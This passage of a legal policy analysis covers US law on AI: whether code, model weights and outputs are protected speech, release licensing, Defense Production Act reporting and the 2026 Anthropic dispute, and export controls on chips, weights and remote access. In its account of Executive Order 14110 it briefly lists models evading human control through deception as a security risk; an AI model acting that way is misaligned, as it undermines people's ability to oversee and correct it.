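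Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a more durable but more limited ruling. Officials let him export a textbook chapter containing encryption code but required a licence for the programs themselves. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code even though it has a function. The court compared code to a musical score, which conveys something to musicians even if most people cannot read it, according to AJR's *First Amendment Watch*. But it also said judges should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back to the trial court to consider the new export rules, without deciding whether the old ones had been constitutional.

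Later courts have often accepted that code can be speech but still upheld restrictions on it. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order addressed what the program did. Mark and Scher list similar outcomes in cases involving files used to make guns and an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. So a developer who established that part of an AI model is speech would still have to show that the particular restriction goes too far.

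### Whether algorithms, weights and outputs are speech

Most of an AI company's research is the kind of material Bernstein wanted to publish. Engineers write training algorithms in ordinary programming languages, discuss them in papers and teach them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects these algorithms, though perhaps less strongly when a company uses them commercially than when an academic publishes them. Developers also write documents setting out the values they want a model to have. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating their contents would raise First Amendment problems too.

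Weights are harder to classify because developers do not write them one by one, and nobody can read a trillion of them as an explanation of anything. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect them. Rozenshtein (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, because weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law can restrict weights because they enable dangerous abilities, and that courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code.

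Mark and Scher compare weights to object code and read the *Bernstein* panel as having denied object code protection. The panel left that question open, which weakens this supporting argument. Weights can also have some expressive use. Researchers publish them so that others can study how a model works, which resembles the scientific exchange that Fletcher wanted to protect. That would help a university laboratory more than a company whose customers only want to run the model, but a licensing law would probably cover both.

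The case for protecting weights relies on what a language model is made from and what it produces. According to another essay in Lawfare, language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves, though it concedes that this is contestable. Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal to regulate AI companies discussed earlier, made a similar point in a June 2026 post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He asked lawyers to look for good test cases and argued that it should count for "quite a bit" that the technology is a large *language* model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear, which seems the safest reading while the only precedents concern source code.

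A model's outputs look more like speech than its weights do, but the model is not a person with a right to speak. The Supreme Court has protected corporations' speech partly because corporations are associations of people, and Mark and Scher doubt that judges would extend this reasoning to software. They expect courts to protect the user instead. Someone who writes a pamphlet with a chatbot is still speaking, even if the chatbot chose most of the words. Readers also have First Amendment rights. In 1965 the Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, although its foreign authors had no such rights.

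Scholars disagree about how far this protection goes. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) proposes treating a model as a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker, which the government can regulate more freely than speech itself. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what a model may say. The answer could depend on what the output does. An essay on vaccines is speech under almost any theory, but a model that breaks into a server is acting, even if it does so by producing text that a computer executes.

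### How strictly a court would review a restriction

If part of an AI model is speech, a court would next ask whether the rule depends on the content of that speech. A ban on political advertisements is content-based, while a ban on all loudspeakers after 10 p.m. is content-neutral. A content-based law must pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws survive. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to be substantially related to an important government interest.

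An AI safety law could include rules that depend on what a model says, such as a requirement that it refuse to explain how to make a pathogen, and rules that don't, such as a requirement that every developer protect its weights from theft. Safety testing can fall into either category, because an examiner usually judges a language model by reading its answers. Mark and Scher advise legislators to prepare for strict scrutiny and think that a carefully drafted law could survive it.

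Mark and Scher rely mainly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an aid group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to organisations that the United States had designated as terrorist. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher argue that a model able to help terrorists make a biological weapon would similarly justify a restriction. The comparison is imperfect because the law in *Holder* dealt with help given to named groups and left people free to speak independently. A ban on releasing model weights would stop a developer from giving them to anyone, including researchers and companies with no connection to terrorism.

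### When a release licence is a prior restraint

A law that classified AI research and stopped its publication would be a prior restraint of the kind Warren imposed on *The Progressive*. The government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks would meet this standard, even if the possible harm is human extinction. Warren, by contrast, could rely on undisputed evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does.

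A licence to release a model is less drastic, because the developer can publish once it gets approval. Courts still distrust such schemes when they apply to speech. An official who can delay or refuse a licence can use that power to silence critics, and applicants may censor themselves to stay on good terms. The *Bernstein* panel cited evidence that software vendors had already done so. The Supreme Court developed its safeguards in cases about film censorship, adult businesses and newspaper vending boxes:

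- The law must give officials clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- Officials must decide within a short, fixed period, and the applicant must not have to wait indefinitely.
- An applicant who loses must be able to get a prompt decision from a court.
- In some schemes, the government must go to court itself and prove that the restriction is justified. Judges disagree about when this applies.

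The Supreme Court has relaxed some of these requirements for content-neutral permits, such as permits for large events in a park. Officials still need adequate standards, and applicants must be able to challenge a refusal.

Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Mark and Scher give similar advice, though Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents their analysis as only a starting point. The advice is sensible because the protections would burden the government much less than losing a lawsuit after it has built the whole system.

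Suppose Congress required a licence before a developer released the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold would determine who had to apply, but not when the agency could refuse. Letting the agency refuse any release "contrary to national security" would repeat the fault the panel found in the encryption rules. Congress could instead list the abilities that justify refusal, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and require the agency to publish its tests and pass marks. The tests' unreliability would then be a legal problem as well as a technical one, because a developer could challenge a refusal in court by showing that slightly rewording a test changed the result.

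Deadlines would create a similar tension, because the agency might want several months to look for a model's hidden abilities, while a court would want a fixed limit. Congress could make the licence take effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline, unless the agency persuades a judge to allow more time. The judge would also need a way to see secret evidence about the model's abilities.

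A refusal would matter most for open-weight models, because their developers distribute them by publishing the weights for anyone to download and run. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Today's export rules already generally exempt published software. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access has a weaker claim to be publishing them, although its customers could still object that the government had cut them off from a tool for speech. A company could also claim that officials had punished it for its opinions, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, and that claim would not depend on whether weights are speech.

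## The Defense Production Act: reporting duties and the threat of compulsion

The Defense Production Act is broader than the controls on nuclear knowledge and encryption. It lets the president give orders to companies in almost any industry inside the United States in the name of "national defense". President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. In February 2026, the Trump administration threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its model to the military without restrictions.

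### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says the original version had seven parts, called titles. Four, including those that let the government requisition property and cap prices and wages, expired in 1953. Of the three that survive, Title I covers contracts and supplies, Title III provides loans and subsidies, and Title VII contains definitions and several separate powers.

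At first the government used the Act only for defence production. Congress has since widened "national defense" to include energy production, space, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Past administrations have used the Act to speed up deliveries of baby formula, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that some of the Act's funding is now going to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Official guidance cited by LawAI allows the use of Title I against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, and some people fear that advanced AI could contribute to all four.

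Title I contains two main powers. The priorities power lets an agency attach a rating to an order, which the supplier must then fill before any unrated one. Of the two ratings, DX takes precedence over DO. The broader allocations power lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. During the Korean War, the government used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers.

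Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements that serve national defence. If the president approves an agreement, companies that carry it out have a defence against antitrust suits, in which a court might otherwise treat cooperation between competitors as a conspiracy.

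Most of the Act is temporary, though section 708 has no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. LawAI's 2024 survey of the Act gave September 2025 as the expiry date for the temporary provisions. They lapsed then, Congress revived them in November for a few months, and a defence bill later extended them to 30 September 2026. On 2 September, President Trump signed a stopgap spending bill that moved the date to 11 December 2026 (section 2004, printed in the Congressional Record, 2026). Title I and section 705 are therefore in force in early December 2026, but they will lapse within days unless Congress acts again.

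According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a pending bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act for longer, to September 2031, and a House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. As of August, it had no companion bill in the Senate.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, in October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or that showed an intent to. The order defined these models partly by size and breadth, and partly by whether they performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security. Examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.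 A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards that stopped customers from using those abilities.

The department was supposed to turn this definition into technical criteria. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times the number used to train GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, so the duty could cover a specialised model far smaller than a leading chatbot.

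A covered developer had to report, on a continuing basis:

- its training activities, and how it protected them against sabotage and theft;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous.

The order also required reports on large computing clusters, including their location and total power. The interim threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Real training runs are slower and would take about 19 to 58 days. The government could thus learn about a site able to train a covered model before anyone used it to do so.

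This was the first US federal duty triggered by a model's scale rather than its use, and it was a light one. Under section 4.2, a developer had to tell the government if tests showed that its model could help someone make a weapon, but it did not need permission to release the model.

By late January 2024 the Commerce Department had begun demanding reports, without publishing a rule. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a rule requiring regular reports. Companies would notify BIS every quarter if they had done a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquired a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

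BIS never finished the rule. Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty existed because a president had decided to use section 705, so the next president could end it without asking Congress. A future president could revive it in the same way for as long as Congress keeps section 705 in force.

### Whether section 705 could support the reporting duty

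Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups called the duty illegal. One critic argued that the Act "is about production… not restriction". LawAI considers this objection weak, and the Act's text supports that view. A duty to report what a model can do does not stop anyone from building or selling it. Title I has also always involved some restriction, because a saucepan maker cannot buy copper that has been allocated to a tank factory.

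Critics also said that AI was not a national emergency, an argument LawAI doubts too. Section 705 does not require a declared emergency, and at present neither does Title I. H.R. 7688 would limit Title I's priorities power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, but the bill would not have helped an AI company in 2024.

Critics had a better argument in the history of section 705. BIS had mostly used it for one-time surveys of the "industrial base", meaning the companies that the armed forces depend on. In February 2022, for example, BIS completed an assessment of supply chains for information technology. Its last survey of the AI industry dated from 1994. Biden's order instead required reports indefinitely, which LawAI calls unusual. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to peacetime surveys, saying they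 would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His objection has no legal force, but it shows how far the 2023 order went beyond earlier practice.

A court would have started with the statute's words, which are broad. Section 705 mentions collecting information by regulation, and a regulation normally stays in force until someone repeals it, which makes a continuing duty easier to defend. BIS also proposed to put the new duty in its existing rules on industrial surveys. It argued that the military would increasingly depend on these models and needed to know whether they were safe and reliable.

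That reasoning fits some of the reports better than others. The Pentagon has an obvious interest in whether thieves could steal or alter the weights of a model it relies on. As a customer, it has a less direct interest in whether the same model would help an amateur make a pathogen, so the government would have had to rely on the parts of the definition of "national defense" that cover homeland security and emergency preparedness. The duty would probably have survived a court challenge, since it affected few companies and asked only for information. But no one had sued by the time LawAI wrote, and the revocation came before any court ruled on the question.

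### The February 2026 threat

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. AP reported that if Anthropic did not accept the terms, it could lose its contract, and officials might designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act.

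Biden had used the Act to collect information. Hegseth appeared to have in mind Title I, which carries criminal penalties for refusing an order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that Republicans had called Biden's milder use "overreach", and that Biden's order would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all. This time Democrats objected, and Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the Act to help officials "extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

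By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the idea and turned to the supply chain designation, according to Lawfare. Anthropic therefore never received an order it could challenge. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected that, if one arrived, the company would comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. The threat could still have worked without an order. James Baker, a former military appeals judge who has studied the Act, observes that merely having a power can give officials enough leverage to get their way in private talks.

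### Whether Title I can compel a changed model

The Pentagon could have used Title I to get ordinary access to Claude ahead of other customers. Agencies regularly use priority ratings to buy software and computing services. But the dispute was over a version of Claude that Anthropic did not offer.

Suppose first that the Pentagon wanted the same model under a contract without Anthropic's two prohibitions. It could argue that the weights and abilities would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could reply that its usage rules were part of the service and that it sold no unrestricted version. BIS's regulations give Anthropic some support, because they let a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". But this protection applies "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", in Rozenshtein's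 summary, so an administration could remove it.

The government could also rely on the allocations power and its reference to "conditions". Rozenshtein thinks this language slightly favors the government, though Bullock considered neither side's case "a slam dunk". Courts have rarely had to interpret the language. Baker calls it the sort of provision that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Anthropic could fairly argue that a power to distribute scarce goods does not extend to rewriting the seller's rules on how customers may use them.

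A new contract might not have been enough, because developers also train models to refuse certain requests. If Claude still declined to help with a weapon, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to retrain it, and a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the Act can force a company to accept a contract for a product it does not normally make. Baker disagrees, because Congress could have clearly granted that power and did not. BIS's own regulations also let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply, again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

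The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, which might cover retraining a model. But a judge applying the major questions doctrine could well want more specific statutory language before letting the Pentagon redesign a company's main product.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is partly comparable to Apple's with the FBI in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that Congress had chosen not to grant the government that power. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that fills gaps in judges' powers, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows the government to compel companies to perform contracts. The Pentagon would therefore have started from a stronger position. But Anthropic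 could have argued under the First Amendment that choosing a model's values is a form of expression and that forced retraining would make the company express values it rejects, though the law on this is unsettled.

### Whether Title I can stop a model

Using Title I to prevent a model's development would be even harder. LawAI describes two ways an administration might try. It could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or order companies that did not to prioritize other work.

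The second method would work only if the government had enough other work to occupy a developer's chips. A priority rating requires a company to fill that order first but does not forbid other work afterward. If a developer had 100,000 chips and the government's orders occupied 30,000 of them, the company could train its next model on the other 70,000.

Allocating chips would be more effective, but the president can use Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Advanced chips might meet this test during a shortage. But if the administration's real aim was to prevent a dangerous model, a developer could argue that it was using a law about shortages as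 a licensing law.

The argument would be stronger against an order blocking the release of a finished model. Publishing the weights does not leave the military with fewer copies. Selling access does use up chips, but a chip shortage would justify only reserving enough computing power for the government, not denying the public all access to the model.

In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocations power to hold back exports of masks and gloves while it decided whether Americans needed them. LawAI overlooked this example when it wrote that no administration had used the power since the Cold War. The order stopped sales only because the goods were useful and in short supply, so it gives little support for withholding a model because it is dangerous.

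Section 708 is better suited to slowing AI development, provided the companies agree, but a developer that refused to join an agreement could carry on training. LawAI suggests that developers could use it to share information about dangerous abilities, follow common safety standards, or limit how quickly they increase the size of training runs. Its antitrust defence protects rivals who might otherwise face lawsuits for agreeing to delay their products. The Attorney General must first find that an agreement that restricts competition less would not achieve the same purpose.

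## Export controls on AI chips and model weights

Export control law lets the Commerce Department stop companies from sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad because of what foreign buyers could do with them. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, is mainly about getting things made and delivered. The department has used export controls since October 2022 to limit China's supply of AI chips. In January 2025 it extended them to the weights of the most powerful AI models, but it never enforced the controls on weights.

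### How the system works

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which, unlike most of the Defense Production Act, has no expiry date. It directs the government to restrict exports that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country and harm American security, and to preserve American leadership in technology. One section authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

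BIS can control an item only if it is "subject to the EAR". Almost everything inside the United States qualifies, as do American-made items wherever they are and foreign products with more than a small share of controlled American content. Foreign direct product rules also cover some items that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. BIS can therefore control an AI chip that a factory in Taiwan makes and ships to Singapore.

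The Commerce Control List describes the items BIS considers sensitive, more than 3,000 by LawAI's count. Each entry has a classification number. Advanced AI chips are under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment, and computers containing those chips are under 4A090. An entry also gives technical specifications and the reasons for control, and those reasons determine which destinations require a licence. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and faces some of the strictest rules. BIS may review an application case by case, or start from a presumption of approval or denial. Some shipments qualify for licence exceptions and need no application.

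An item that is not on the control list can still need a licence because of its recipient or intended use. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive specified items without a licence. Exporters also need a licence if they know that an item will help to make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Americans need one to support such work through a contract or a job. BIS can also impose a new licence requirement on a single company by letter.

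Many entries on the list describe what an item can do, setting limits on the accuracy of machine tools and the speed of computers, much as the old encryption rules limited key length. In the 1990s officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, and they had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary machines caught up. Export controls are the closest existing American law comes to capability-based regulation of AI, but they apply only when someone transfers an item abroad or releases technology to a foreigner. A developer could train a model that helps amateurs make biological weapons and sell it to every American citizen in the country without an export licence.

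Where the EAR do apply, BIS can act quickly. ECRA exempts its rules from the public comment procedure that other agencies must follow, so BIS often puts a rule into force first and takes comments afterwards. The Act also removes the usual right to challenge an agency's decision in court as arbitrary. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

### The chip thresholds

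The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China chips that met two limits. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, and the second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS now calls the score total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The 2 in the formula is there because each multiply-and-add step is two operations: multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The formula includes bit length, the size of the numbers, because a chip can process shorter numbers faster. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when the rule came out, can perform 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. The A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but they have half the bit length, so the score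 stays the same.

Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China that calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, slow enough to fall outside the rule. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now falls into the top tier if its density is at least 5.92. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. Without this test, a buyer could get the same computing power by connecting more small, efficient chips.

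The 2023 changes also created a lower tier for weaker chips. Exporters can send some of these chips to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice. The changes extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell some controlled chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. One example in the rule is Nvidia's H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is more than three times the A100's. An exporter must show that American customers will not face delays, send China no more than half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the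 United States, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips.

This easier review covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in another country. An exporter may therefore be more likely to get a licence to ship H200s to a buyer in Beijing than to that buyer's subsidiary in Malaysia.

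### From chips to models

The chip rules restrict an input to AI development, whatever model the buyer plans to train. BIS was originally concerned that China's military and intelligence services could use even a small number of chips for weapons design, battlefield decisions and surveillance. By 2025 it was also worried about clusters in other countries that were large enough to train frontier models.

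The controls make such training more expensive. Running at 40% of its top speed, a cluster of about 29,000 H200s would need 100 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer using chips just under the 4,800 limit would need about 96,000 of them to finish in the same time, and would have to buy, power and connect them all. The controls are less effective against a developer that finds a more efficient training method or copies a stronger model's abilities through distillation.

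Buyers have also found ways around the controls. In explaining its 2025 rule, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. A company can instead rent computing power from a foreign data centre without owning a chip.

### Classification 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to send top-tier AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and caps on how many chips most other countries could receive. It also created classification 4E091 for the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. That count included later refinement but not collecting and preparing data.

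BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's basic design, and competitors can sometimes work it out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone who obtains the weights can remove the developer's safeguards more easily and make unlimited copies, so the effects of a single theft could be permanent. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It saw no point in controlling models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable models.

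The licence requirement applied worldwide. BIS would presumptively deny applications except those for 18 allied destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those 18 could use a licence exception to store weights in most other countries if they followed security rules, but not in China or elsewhere in Group D:5. These companies' foreign employees did not need separate licences. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough model on such chips in Brazil would have needed a BIS licence to send the weights to Argentina.

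The rule put no new limits on using a model through an app or over the internet. A customer in India could have kept using a model whose weights the developer could not send there. BIS wanted foreign users to benefit from the models without having the weights.

The rule had two main exemptions. One covered any model whose weights the developer had published, along with versions modified using no more than 2 × 10^25 operations of further training, or in some cases more. The other covered unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, since a hostile government would have no reason to steal a weaker model. BIS would compare models by their scores on widely used tests and convert the result into training compute. If the best published model performed like one that normally takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, an unpublished model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even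 though it exceeded the original threshold.

This exemption would have let the threshold rise with the technology, unlike the fixed limits in other AI laws. It would also have made the control depend on test scores, despite their weaknesses. Because the exemption counted published models from any country, a Chinese company could have freed many American models from control by publishing a strong model.

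The rule left unsettled whether model weights are "technology" under ECRA, which defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use something. A chip blueprint fits that definition well, but a model's weights are closer to a working product than to instructions for making one. BIS put weights in the list's "technology" category but never enforced the control, so no company had reason to challenge the classification in court.

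### Why published weights fall outside the EAR

The exemption for published models followed an older principle. Software and technology are "published" under the EAR once the public can get them and pass them on without restriction, and published material is generally not subject to the EAR. Weights therefore count as published if anyone can download and share them, but not if the developer gives them only to approved researchers.

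Export controls do not cover published weights, so the end-use and end-user controls on items do not apply to them either. A Chinese military laboratory can download them as freely as anyone else. The separate restriction on Americans' activities might still apply if a developer knowingly helped that laboratory adapt the model to design a weapon.

The law is strictest for developers who keep their weights secret. A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to one customer in India, but not to post them online for the whole world. In defending this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in January 2025 that it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that it thought published models were weaker than the best unpublished ones. It also valued published models for safety research and for small firms, such as those building translation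 tools. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching.

The exclusion is part of BIS's regulations, so a future administration could try to narrow it, as the Commerce Department did for encryption in the 1990s. Doing the same for model weights would revive the First Amendment dispute over requiring licences to publish code.

### What happened in May 2025

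The AI Diffusion Rule was to require companies to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced the rule's "rescission", but sources disagree about whether it repealed the rule or only stopped enforcing it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formalise the rescission later with a notice in the Federal Register.

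That notice took 18 months to appear. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) described the 2025 announcement only as a decision not to enforce the rule's new requirements. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, stating that it "has never been enforced". Classification 4E091 was part of the regulations for 22 months, but no company had to comply with it. It was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the department used other legal grounds to order Anthropic to get a licence for its models.

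The delay also caused confusion about chips. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved an older requirement, covering sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese companies outside China, into the same provision as its new worldwide requirement. Exporters asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing both. According to the May 2026 guidance, the older requirement had applied all along.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

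The rule that removed 4E091 also covers the rental of computing power. It requires a licence to export an advanced chip, or to transfer one abroad, if the seller knows that a data centre will use it to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another Group D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

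"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach that level. Running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eighth of the computing used to train GPT-4. The threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a frontier model. The rule counts linked sites together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between data centres that it runs as one network.

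The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat. So the licence decision depends on the chip's performance, the customer's nationality and, in this one case, the customer's use.

The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

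BIS controls the chips but not their rental because ECRA gives it power over exports, reexports and transfers of items. When a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, it sends data and receives results, but the chips stay in Malaysia. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless the provider also transfers technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in June 2026, would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The new rule restricts remote use indirectly, by making a licence for the hardware depend on who will use it remotely.

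This approach is harder to defend when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after its chips have arrived. The EAR treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator may need a licence even though the chips never move. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster, some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

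Data centres inside the United States seem to fall outside the rule. An operator in Virginia that buys chips from an American supplier exports nothing, so a Chinese company could apparently rent the same computing power there without triggering this licence requirement.

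## The June 2026 export control order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. The department had already applied export controls to AI chips and, on paper, to model weights. This order instead covered a service that customers use over the internet while the weights stay on servers the company controls. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court ruled on its legality.

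### The release, the letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block requests for potentially harmful hacking work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. US officials had tested Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the officials had also approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

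Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American citizens, to whom the order did not apply.

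Negotiations began almost immediately, and Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a letter on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the letter did not mention Fable 5.

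Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick relied on a new evaluation of the risk and on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

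### Two accounts of the risk

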